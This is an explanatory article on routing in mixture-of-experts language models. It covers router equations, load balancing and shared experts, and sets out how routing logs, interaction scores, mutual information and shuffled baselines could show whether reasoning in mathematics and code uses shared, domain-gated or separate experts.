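# Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models as a test of whether reasoning is organised by domain

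## How routing works in a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each piece of input. The design is now common in large language models because it lets developers add parameters without a proportional increase in computation per word. Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*).

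In every mixture-of-experts layer, the model selects which experts to run on each piece of text, and researchers can log these choices to study how the model works. If a model uses the same machinery for a proof, a program and a legal argument, some of the same experts should appear in all three logs. If it uses separate machinery for each subject, the logs should differ. An intermediate possibility is that the model has shared machinery, but the subject determines whether it is used. How well the logs can distinguish these cases depends on the mechanics of routing, which are fairly simple.

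### The transformer layer and its replacement

A language model first splits text into tokens: words, parts of words, digits, brackets, stretches of white space. It turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer does two things in turn. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, so that the vector for "it" can come to carry the noun that "it" stands for. A feed-forward block then transforms each vector on its own, without reference to its neighbours. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of overwriting it:

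H = X + Attention(Norm(X))

Y = H + FeedForward(Norm(H))

X holds the vectors that enter the layer, Y holds the vectors that leave it, and Norm rescales vectors to keep their numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it at a given layer. In Mixtral, this vector contains 4,096 numbers. Attention runs before the feed-forward block, so the hidden state that reaches the block contains information about the context as well as the token itself. The same word can therefore have quite different hidden states in a recipe and in a Python script.

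A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention block of an ordinary layer but replaces its single feed-forward block with several of the same shape and different weights, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts. Mixtral has eight experts in each of its 32 layers. Nobody assigns subjects to them. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026), an explainer from the Vector Institute in Toronto, points out that there is no ready-made "code expert" or "reasoning expert"; an expert acquires whatever role it has during training.

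### One token through the router

The router is a single matrix W with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's hidden state h gives one score per expert:

z = W h

For a Mixtral layer W contains about 33,000 numbers, which is tiny next to the experts themselves. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the rest entirely. Call the chosen set S. The layer rescales the surviving probabilities so that they again add up to one, and its output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

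gᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ, with the sum running over the experts in S

output = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), again over the experts in S

*Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026), a study of routing in reasoning models, uses this form. For example, suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2, and a token's scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and -1.0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, which sum to 12.12, so the probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 run because they have the two highest probabilities. Dividing 0.61 and 0.22 by their sum gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is 0.73 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.27 times the output of expert 2.

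A routing log that lists only the chosen experts doesn't show that expert 1 contributes almost three times as much weight as expert 2. It also omits expert 3, whose score was not far behind. A fairly small change in the hidden state could have raised that score from 0.5 to 1.1, and the log would then have listed expert 3 instead of expert 2. Some studies therefore record the scores of all the experts before the selection, while others record only which experts were selected. Wang and colleagues use the scores to predict what a model is doing and the selections to find which experts take part.

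Models differ in how they turn scores into weights. Mixtral selects two experts first and then applies softmax to their scores, which gives the same weights as rescaling afterwards. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI and gives an equation for it that omits the rescaling. Under that equation, the token above would get weights of 0.61 and 0.22 and a somewhat smaller output. Some models replace softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. None of these choices alters the ranking of the experts, so the same experts are selected and only their weights change.

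Four open models appear repeatedly in research on routing: Mixtral, OLMoE, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and Moonshot AI's Moonlight-16B-A3B. *Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the configurations of the Qwen3 and Moonlight models side by side.

| Model | Routed experts run per token | Shared experts | Overlap expected by chance | Possible selections per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
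| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | none | 25% | 28 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | none | 12.5% | about 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | none | 6.25% | about 1.4 trillion |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 6 of 64 | 2 | 9.4% | about 75 million |

The fourth column gives the share of one token's experts that a second token would also get if both drew their experts at random. This share differs by a factor of four between Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so raw overlap figures from different models are not directly comparable. The model selects experts separately in each layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, so each token adds 384 entries to the log. Expert 17 in one layer is unrelated to expert 17 in the next layer or in another model.

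### Shared experts and load balancing

Moonlight's two shared experts run on every token, whatever the router's scores. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, proposed both shared experts and replacing a few large experts with many small ones. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that shared experts are meant to hold knowledge needed in all contexts, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. The equation for the layer's output includes the shared experts as a second sum, without router weights.

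It isn't settled whether adding a shared expert, which processes every token, helps. Muennighoff and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one that chose 4 of 32 routed experts and one that chose 3 of 31 and also used a shared expert. The two performed similarly, but the model with the shared expert did slightly worse. The researchers think this is because fixing one expert cuts the number of possible selections per layer from 35,960 to 4,495, and they left shared experts out of OLMoE.

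Load balancing is meant to prevent a few experts from receiving most of the tokens. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router scores it higher and sends it still more. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without load balancing, its first layer sent every token to a single expert. A second expert later began to receive some of the tokens, but nearly all the others stayed idle while still taking up memory.

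The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts and, for a given batch, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to expert i. With four experts and k = 1, the term equals 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1 when the experts are used evenly, and 4 when every token goes to one expert with full probability. Training thus lowers the router's probabilities for heavily used experts. OLMoE multiplies the term by 0.01 before adding it to the main loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a larger multiplier spreads tokens more evenly across experts but can make the model worse at its main task of predicting text.

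In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) replace the extra loss with a bias for each expert, a number added to its score only when selecting experts. After every training batch, the procedure counts the tokens each expert received, lowers the bias of those above the average by a small fixed step and raises the bias of those below it. In the four-expert example, suppose that expert 2 has been receiving too many tokens and its bias has fallen to -0.6. Its selection score is now 0.4, below expert 3's 0.5, so the token goes to experts 1 and 3. Their weights still come from the original scores, 2.0 and 0.5, and are about 0.82 and 0.18. In a test model with one billion parameters, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more tokens than an equal share under the added loss and 4% more under the bias method, which also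 gave slightly better text prediction. Moonlight uses this kind of bias correction.

Both methods balance the total number of tokens each expert receives, so an expert can run almost entirely on code if other experts handle the prose. But they discourage a routed expert that runs on nearly everything, and such an expert is one obvious form that a common reasoning component could take.

### Prompts, rollouts and reinforcement learning

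A language model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, but it generates its response, called a rollout, one token at a time, appending each token to the text before producing the next. The router does the same calculation in both cases. A researcher can therefore recover a rollout's routing by feeding the finished rollout back in as input, without generating it again. Occasionally, when two experts' scores are nearly tied, rounding differences lead the router to choose a different expert than it did the first time.

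Studies of routing need to cover the answers a model generates as well as the questions it reads, even though generating takes much more compute. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) took pairs of queries that matched in one respect and differed in another, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain or in mathematical language. They tracked expert use in a model named Ling-mini from the prompt into the answer. Expert use within each pair was almost identical while the model read the prompts. Once it started writing, some pairs stayed close and others diverged sharply, and the prompt routing gave no indication of which pairs would diverge. This fits the router equation, because the scores depend on the hidden states of the tokens being processed, and the answer's tokens don't exist yet when the model reads the prompt. Lee and colleagues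 likewise found that the question and answer parts of training examples produce different routing, and handled them separately. A routing log taken from short mathematics questions is therefore mostly evidence of how a model reads such questions, rather than how it reasons about them.

Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several rollouts for the same problem. A program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running the code against tests, and assigns a reward. Training raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts that scored well and lowers it for those that scored badly. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this method doesn't require worked solutions for the model to imitate, but it does require problems whose answers a program can check. Such problems are abundant in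 mathematics and code but not in most kinds of prose, so the training tends to concentrate on mathematics and code. It can alter the experts, the attention weights that shape the hidden states and, unless the developer freezes it, the router matrix. A change in routing after such training could come from any of the three, because each expert's output becomes part of the hidden states that the routers in later layers score.

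### What a routing log contains and what it misses

Routing data is appealing partly because it is easy to collect and analyse. The model already selects experts as it runs, so logging its selections takes very little extra work. The selections are discrete, which makes them easy to count and compare, whereas a hidden state in Qwen3-30B-A3B is a list of 2,048 numbers that researchers must first work out how to interpret. The log covers every token in every mixture-of-experts layer, so a researcher can follow a chain of reasoning sentence by sentence.

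The log of expert selections also contains much of the information in the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder that saw only the expert selections of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and recovered 91% of the tokens in 32-token passages. This makes the log harder to use for studying reasoning, since it will differ between mathematics and prose because the words and symbols differ, whether or not the reasoning does.

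Routing logs leave out some of the model's computation. Attention does much of the processing in any transformer, but it uses the same weights for every token, so there is no selection to record. If a model checks an equation by looking back at an earlier line, it does so through attention. The result reaches the router in the hidden state, but the log doesn't record the operation itself. Shared experts run on every token, so a count would show them at 100% on every kind of text, and Wang and colleagues exclude them in *Routes of Reasoning* for that reason. In Moonlight, this removes two of the eight experts that run on each token, and those two are the most likely to hold something common to all subjects. Routing statistics from such a model could therefore make its reasoning look more divided by subject than it is.

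The log also doesn't record what happens inside an expert. Each expert is itself a network, with thousands of internal units in Mixtral's case, and different inputs can activate different units. One expert might process closing brackets in code and the ends of subordinate clauses in prose in unrelated ways, and the log would show the same expert number for both. Conversely, training can leave two experts with largely redundant functions, as ElKady and colleagues note, so a proof and a program could go to different experts but undergo much the same computation.

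## What shared, domain-gated and parallel reasoning would look like in routing data

Suppose a model has computed 17 × 24 = 408 partway through a mathematics problem. It may then compute 17 × 25 − 17 to see whether the answer agrees. In a programming problem, the same model may take a function it has just written and trace it line by line with an empty list as input. Both passages check earlier work, but they share few symbols and draw on different facts.

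Under *shared reasoning*, the same components check both mathematics and code. The hidden state carries some sign that a check is under way, and the routers respond by selecting particular experts, whatever the subject. Under *domain-gated reasoning*, the model has common checking components, but the subject determines whether they run. They might run often after an equation and rarely after a function, even though they can check both. Under *parallel reasoning*, the model has one set of components for checking mathematics and another for checking code, and neither works on the other subject.

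A real model could easily combine these cases, for example with shared components in its middle layers and separate ones near the output. The pure cases are still useful because they lead to different predictions.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table covers what experts do in code after a researcher has identified them as "checking" experts on mathematics. Disabling an expert means preventing the router from selecting it, and forcing it on means making the router select it.

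| Hypothesis | Routing during checks | Disabling the maths-checking experts in code | Forcing them on during code checks | Code after reinforcement learning on maths alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | The same experts run more often than usual in both domains | Code checks get worse | Little change, since they already run | Code checks improve, through experts that code already used |
| Domain-gated | Some experts run more often in maths checks but not in code checks | Little change, since code rarely engages them | Code checks improve | Code checks start to use the maths-checking experts if training opens the gate for code as well; otherwise no change |
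| Parallel | Different experts run more often in each domain | Little change | No improvement, and possibly harm | The maths-checking experts may change, but code checks don't |

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction close to the one about disabling. They gave six models 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons (the individual units inside feed-forward blocks) that mattered most to the answer. They then replaced those neurons' activations with values from the other prompt in the pair and measured accuracy on all the other tasks. They argued that if reasoning is modular, this should damage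 tasks in the same domain and spare the rest. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

That looks like parallel reasoning, but it doesn't show how mathematics compares with code, because Han and colleagues put arithmetic, logic and code together in the formal domain. In their data, mathematics shares substantially more neurons with code than with physical reasoning. So a model could use separate machinery for formal and physical problems but the same machinery for proofs and programs. Their tasks also require the model to produce only the next piece of text, so it has no earlier result of its own to check.

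Researchers seem able to locate and disable a model's checking of its own answers, at least in a narrow setting. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that switching off as few as three attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, stopped the model from verifying its answers, and it went on generating text indefinitely. Routing logs omit attention, so if a model still checks its answers after a researcher disables some experts, the checking may be happening in the attention heads.

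*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) is the main source for the idea of a gate. It distinguishes a reasoning mechanism, such as verifying an intermediate result or backtracking, from the heuristic that determines when to use it. To test whether reasoning training teaches a model the mechanisms or the heuristics, the paper compares nine reasoning models with their base models and builds a hybrid for each pair. The base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the procedure identifies the kind of reasoning step the reasoning model is taking and adds a corresponding vector to the base model's hidden state. Each hybrid has only 5 to 15 such vectors.

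The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model on mathematics benchmarks for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 11% for the four trained to imitate another model's worked solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. The results suggest this but don't establish it, because the vectors were trained to push the base model towards the reasoning model's tokens, and such a vector could add a new mechanism as well as trigger an existing one. The benchmarks were also all mathematical, so the results don't show whether a model that learns when to use a mechanism in mathematics can also do so in code.

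If training on mathematics does improve code, that would not be enough to establish shared reasoning, because opening a gate would have the same effect on scores. Comparing routing on the same code text before and after training should distinguish the two. If reasoning is shared, the relevant experts already ran during code checks before training, whereas if it is domain-gated, they start to run there only afterwards. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tests a related prediction within arithmetic. It uses a circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components and connections that supports a task, to predict whether the model can solve a given problem in another format. By the same logic, the overlap between the circuits for mathematics and code before training should predict how much training on one helps the other.

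### A constructed example

Testing the predictions about routing requires at least four selection frequencies for each expert, one for checks and one for all other steps in mathematics, and the same two in code. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They are higher than most real ones, since each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would have a frequency of only 0.0625 if all its experts were used equally.

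| Expert (constructed) | Maths checking | Maths other | Code checking | Code other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The useful quantities are the rise during checking in each domain and the difference between the two rises, which statisticians call the interaction:

interaction = (maths checking − maths other) − (code checking − code other)

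Expert A: (0.50 − 0.20) − (0.46 − 0.20) = 0.30 − 0.26 = 0.04

Expert B: (0.60 − 0.60) − (0.15 − 0.15) = 0 − 0 = 0

Expert C: (0.50 − 0.20) − (0.20 − 0.20) = 0.30 − 0 = 0.30

Expert A is used more when the step occurs, in both domains. Expert B's use depends on the domain, not on the step. Expert C is used more when the step occurs, but only in mathematics. The interaction alone can't separate A from B because it is near zero for both. A's use rises by a similar amount in each domain, while B's barely rises in either, so one has to look at the two rises as well.

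A study that compared only mathematics with code would mistake expert A for a mathematics expert. Suppose checks make up 40% of the tokens in the mathematics sample and 10% in the code sample. Expert A's overall frequency is then 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.32 in mathematics and 0.1 × 0.46 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.226 in code. Almost all of this difference comes from how much checking each sample contains.

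The choice of baseline can also distort comparisons of scores across domains. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues score an expert by its selection frequency during a step minus its overall frequency in the dataset. The overall frequency includes the step itself, so the score equals the rise multiplied by the share of tokens that belong to other steps. With the same proportions of checking, expert A would score 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18 in mathematics and 0.46 − 0.226 = 0.234 in code, although its rise is larger in mathematics. Wang and colleagues use the score only to rank experts within one dataset, where the multiplier is the same for every expert and doesn't affect the ranking.

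A real analysis also needs an error margin on the interaction. The thousands of tokens in one rollout are far from independent because they all concern the same problem, so the margin should come from resampling whole problems. With only a few dozen problems, an interaction of 0.04 could easily be noise.

### Why expert C fits two hypotheses

Expert C could contain a general checking component that code doesn't activate, or a component that only works on mathematics. Its four selection frequencies would be the same either way, because they record when the expert runs, not what it could do on other inputs.

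Under parallel reasoning, there should be a counterpart in code, some expert D with frequencies of 0.20, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.20, and an interaction of −0.30. Finding one would make parallel reasoning somewhat more plausible, but D might respond to words that are common in code checks, such as "index" or "edge case", without doing any checking. Not finding one wouldn't rule out parallel reasoning, since code checking could happen in attention or in shared experts.

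Disabling C during code checks wouldn't distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict little change. A better test is to force C on during code checks and count how many planted bugs the model catches. If it catches more, and forcing on a random expert that is active about as often overall has no such effect, then C can help with code and was inactive because of the domain. Finding no improvement would be weaker evidence, because C might depend on an attention head in an earlier layer that is also inactive in code. In that case, forcing on C alone wouldn't be enough to make the gated reasoning work.

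Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extract a circuit for each of ten tasks and compare the circuits in two ways. Structural overlap is the share of connections that two circuits have in common. To measure functional overlap, they run one task while only another task's circuit receives the real input, and every other connection carries values from a corrupted version of the prompt. If the model still gets the answer right, that circuit is sufficient for the task. They measure both because two circuits with few connections in common may still support each other's tasks. In the five models they compared, arithmetic circuits did not support linguistic tasks, even when both tasks involved parsing a nested structure. The same test could show whether the circuit for checking mathematics can support checking in code.

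Expert A is also less clear-cut than it looks. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that an expert typically specialises in a collection of unrelated fine-grained features and can apply different transformations depending on the input. They reason in part that features which rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Checks of equations and checks of functions rarely occur together, so they might end up in the same expert for that reason alone. Disabling A would then damage both, as shared reasoning predicts, even though A contained two separate procedures. Telling shared reasoning from separate procedures would require testing whether the same neurons inside A matter in both domains.

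Damage confined to one domain also has more than one explanation. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that the neurons which predict false statements differ between subjects. Two of the three explanations it considers are relevant here: each subject may have its own reasoning circuits, or the model may store knowledge about each subject in different places. An expert that holds facts about binomial coefficients would look important for checking mathematics and irrelevant to checking code. But disabling it should also harm the original derivation, which uses the same facts. A researcher who disables checking experts should therefore measure the damage to other steps as well as to checks.

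### Separating domain from token type

An expert that responds to equals signs will look like a mathematics expert in any sample where mathematics has more equals signs than code. The design with four frequencies doesn't remove this problem, because checks in mathematics have their own vocabulary. An expert C might respond only to the phrase "plugging back in" and not to the checking itself.

Mutual information gives a way to measure the problem and remove part of it. It is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the choice of expert E and the domain D,

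I(E; D) = Σ p(e, d) log₂ [ p(e, d) / (p(e) p(d)) ]

with the sum running over all combinations of expert and domain. It is zero if both domains use the experts in the same proportions. For two equally common domains it reaches one bit if the expert always gives the domain away. The conditional version calculates the same quantity separately for each token and takes the average, weighted by how common the tokens are:

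I(E; D | token) = Σ p(t) I(E; D | token = t)

In another constructed case, an expert runs on every equals sign and on no other token. Equals signs make up 60% of the mathematics sample and 20% of the code sample, and the samples are equal in size. Knowing whether the expert runs then gives about 0.12 bits of information about the domain. But once the token is known, the domain makes no difference to whether the expert runs, so the conditional information is zero, as it should be for an expert that responds only to a symbol.

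Top-k routing selects several experts at once, so E needs a convention, such as giving each of the k selected experts a probability of 1/k. *DuoMI* (2026), which concerns models that pass text through the same layers more than once, shows that the conditional information is then the average fraction of selected experts that change from one pass to the next. The same formula works for domains when routing is consistent. If an equals sign always goes to one set of eight experts in mathematics and to another set of eight in code, and the sets share six experts, the information is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25 bits.

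*DuoMI* holds both the token and its entire context fixed, but a study of domains can't, because the context determines the domain and fixing it would leave no difference in domain to measure. I(E; D | token) therefore removes only the effect of the current token. An equals sign in a proof has different neighbours from one in a script, so a positive value could reflect those neighbours, the subject matter, the reasoning step or any combination of them. To study checking in particular, one has to hold the step fixed as well and compute I(E; D | token, step), or hold the domain fixed instead and compute I(E; step | token, domain).

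Tokens that occur in only one domain contribute nothing to the measure, because the token already reveals the domain. The measure therefore depends entirely on tokens that domains share, such as "so", "the" and "=", and misses how the routers handle domain-specific ones. Rare shared tokens are also a problem, because estimates of information from small samples are too high on average. If a token occurs only twice in each domain, its routing can seem to carry a lot of information about the domain by chance.

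*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi, 2026) shows how to check for such artefacts. Gopinath and colleagues trained a small English and German model with eight experts per mixture-of-experts layer and measured how much information its routing carried about whether a word was a lexical, grammatical or syntactic example. This measure peaked at 0.1148. Shuffling the category labels between sentences reduced it to 0.0003, so chance can't explain the effect. But an untrained router still gave 0.0274, about a quarter of the peak. This is expected because different kinds of words have different hidden states, and even a random matrix will send different vectors to different experts. Some information about category remained after they conditioned on language, but they acknowledge that they haven't fully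 separated category from the identity of the words.

Some information will probably remain after conditioning on the token. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared routing at points where different rollouts produced the same token. At the token that ends a Qwen model's answer, fewer than 5% of nearest neighbours in routing came from a different problem. However, the comparison did not fully control for the token the model was processing. The study recorded routing while the model was predicting the shared token, so the last token it had processed was the previous one, which could differ between rollouts. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) finds that token identity dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle layers, so it is better to report the conditional information layer by layer than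 as one average.

Controlled prompts are an alternative to statistical correction. Kisako and colleagues gave models the same sums in digits and in number words, and also asked them to spell out an expression without calculating it. The models used similar circuits to calculate in digits and in words, but different circuits to spell out the same expression. A similar experiment on checking would place the same equation in a rollout twice, once as a new result and once as a check of an earlier one.

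### How much overlap to expect by chance

Many studies pick the experts most associated with a step in each of two domains and measure how much the two sets overlap. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of ten share five experts, there are fifteen distinct experts in total, so the Jaccard overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Some papers divide by the size of one set instead, which would give 0.50 here.

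Two random sets of 10 experts, each drawn from the same 128, share 10 × 10 / 128 = 0.78 experts on average. Dividing by the corresponding union size gives an overlap of 0.78 / (20 − 0.78), or about 0.04. About 43% of random pairs of sets share no experts. An overlap of 0.20 looks large compared with the random average of 0.04.

But that standard is wrong if some experts are popular. Suppose that the router chooses 20 of the 128 experts most often on every kind of text, and that the top ten for any label always come from those 20. Two unrelated labels would then share 10 × 10 / 20 = 5 experts on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33, which would not be evidence of shared reasoning. Subtracting each expert's usual frequency only partly corrects for this. An expert that runs on 1% of tokens can't fall by more than one percentage point, whereas the frequency of one that runs on 40% can move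 a long way in either direction, so popular experts tend to have the largest differences even when the labels are meaningless.

Popular experts stay popular when the step labels are shuffled, so selecting the top experts again and measuring the overlap of the new sets shows how much overlap they produce by themselves. Wang and colleagues did this for top-ten sets in Qwen3-30B-A3B, shuffling labels only within each reasoning trace so that every trace kept its subject and its number of each label. The overlap was 0.202 with shuffled labels, five times the value for random sets, and 0.511 with the true labels. The shuffled baseline may still be slightly too low, because neighbouring sentences often have the same label and similar routing, and shuffling breaks up those runs. Shifting the whole sequence of labels along the trace by a random distance would preserve them.

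The same issue arises for neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) selects the most important neurons for each domain and compares the sets from two samples of text. If a layer has ten experts with 100 neurons each, two random sets of 50 neurons would have 5% in common on average. If both sets were drawn from the same busy expert, the figure would be 50%. The paper therefore uses a baseline that draws neurons at random but keeps the number from each expert fixed. For the top 6.25% of neurons, the overlap between samples from the same domain exceeded this baseline by 22 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model, so the samples had more neurons in common than busy experts alone would explain.

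Jaccard overlap also ignores how much weight each expert receives. If the router gives two experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27 for one token and reverses them for another, the sets are identical and the overlap is 1. Chen and colleagues use a weighted version, which compares each expert's weights for the two tokens and divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. In this example, that gives (0.27 + 0.27) / (0.73 + 0.73), or about 0.37. A weighted measure needs its own shuffled baseline, because a popular expert with a large weight also raises the weighted overlap.

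## Counts of expert use on mathematics, code and prose

The simplest way to look for a division by subject is to run text from several domains through a model and count how often the router chooses each expert. This count combines planning, deriving and checking, so it can't distinguish the three hypotheses for any one reasoning step. It can show how much routing differs between domains and whether mathematics and code share any experts. Researchers have reported nearly opposite results, sometimes for the same model, and much of the disagreement seems to come from which tokens they counted.

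### Mixtral and OLMoE in 2024

Jiang and colleagues looked for Mixtral experts that had specialised in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. They counted how often each expert was selected on text from The Pile, a large public collection from many sources, in the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer (0, 15 and 31). The distributions for scientific papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers were very similar in all three layers. Only DM Mathematics, a set of synthetic exercises, differed slightly, mostly in the first and last layers. They think this is because the exercises are artificial and cover only a small part of natural language.

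Syntax seemed to affect routing more than topic did. Mixtral always sent the indentation in code to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. When a word such as "self" in Python took up several tokens, they often went through the same expert. Neighbouring tokens in general tended to share experts. In layer 15, 62% to 67% of pairs of consecutive tokens shared at least one of their two experts, compared with 46% expected by chance.

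Muennighoff and colleagues reached a different conclusion about OLMoE. They defined domain specialisation as the share of a domain's tokens for which the router selects a given expert. On particular kinds of text, the router selected many experts far more or less often than the 12.5% expected by chance. One expert in the first layer ran on nearly 100% of the tokens in scientific papers. On C4, a general crawl of the web, the model used its experts much more evenly.

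They applied the same measure to Mixtral, whose chance level is 25%, and found its experts close to that level in every layer and domain. Jiang and colleagues put chance at 12.5%, which fits an expert's share of all selections rather than its share of tokens. So the two papers agree about Mixtral, and their results differ mainly because the models differ.

Muennighoff and colleagues conjecture that Mixtral's developers may have initialised it from Mistral's earlier dense model, which has a single feed-forward block per layer. Mixtral's experts would then have started as copies of the same block, which could limit how far they diverged. Mixtral also has eight large experts per layer where OLMoE has 64 small ones, and an expert that handles a quarter of all tokens has less room to specialise. Comparing the two finished models can't separate these explanations.

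The OLMoE paper also measured *vocabulary specialisation*, the share of a given token's occurrences that go to one expert. In layer 7, code from GitHub and scientific papers often used the same experts, but this overlap may reflect shared vocabulary rather than shared reasoning. One of those experts, number 4, mostly received terms such as "sq", "YR" and "GHz". Muennighoff and colleagues point out that measurements are common in scientific papers and probably in code too, but rare in books. Another expert, used often for books, received words such as "brother", "daughter" and "husband". Experts 23 and 48 handled connecting words, including "Therefore", "So" and "Then". These words occur in every kind of argument, so counts would show both experts active in many domains whether or not they do any reasoning.

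In the later layers, routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the token it had just read. A count based only on the words in a text can therefore miss part of what determines the routing.

Vocabulary probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Words such as "the" and "of" make up a good part of any English text. If an expert runs on nearly every token in scientific papers but on a much smaller share of general web text, the model must be sending many of these words to different experts in the two kinds of text. The difference has to come from the context, which could be the subject, the style or nearby LaTeX formatting.

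### The same experts for every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that specialisation is far less common than researchers believe. They studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which runs 6 of 64 routed experts on each token plus two shared experts. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. For each question, they recorded the router's probabilities for all experts in every layer, by default at the last token. They averaged these probabilities within each domain and kept the k experts with the highest averages, where k is the number the model normally runs.

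The average Jaccard overlap between domains was 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, two domains therefore share about seven and a half of their top eight experts on average, whereas two random sets would share one. The lowest reported overlap was 0.53, in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

They then searched each layer for a "standing committee", a small group of experts that ranks highly in almost every domain. Candidates had to be in the top k for more than 80% of domains, or at least eight of the nine. The committee consisted of the candidates that no other candidate beat on both average rank and consistency of rank. Committees had one to five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. In OLMoE, committees received between 14.5% and 44%.

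These numbers describe one position in each prompt, and the text there may well be similar in every subject. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with a fixed cue such as "Answer:". If these prompts did, the router processed the same token at the end of a chemistry question and a law question, so high overlap is unsurprising.

The paper's figures for concentration fit this reading. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of it. If a layer gave equal weight to the same k of its N experts on every question, and none to the rest, its coefficient would be

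Gini = 1 − k/N

This formula gives 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, close to the paper's reported values of 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. Across nine domains, then, the models put nearly all their weight on about as many experts as they use for a single token. The formula also accounts for most of the difference between Qwen3-30B-A3B's coefficient and the lower ones, which Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute to larger expert pools tending to concentrate. The concentration in all three models is compatible with the OLMoE paper's finding that experts are used fairly evenly on web text, because that count covered every token.

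Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether the committees depend on the multiple-choice format. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 passages of C4 in ten languages, sorted into four groups, and again found committees of one to four experts, which held between 12% and 66% of the weight. Most of the members changed with the corpus, but some recurred. In the fourteen layers where the paper lists committees for both corpora, 8 of the 28 committee members on web text also belong to the committee for MMLU, whereas random selection would give about one. The passages were grouped by language, so this test doesn't compare mathematics or code with prose.

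Committee membership also depends on the number of active experts. When OLMoE ran six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original committee members remained, and with four experts only 17% did.

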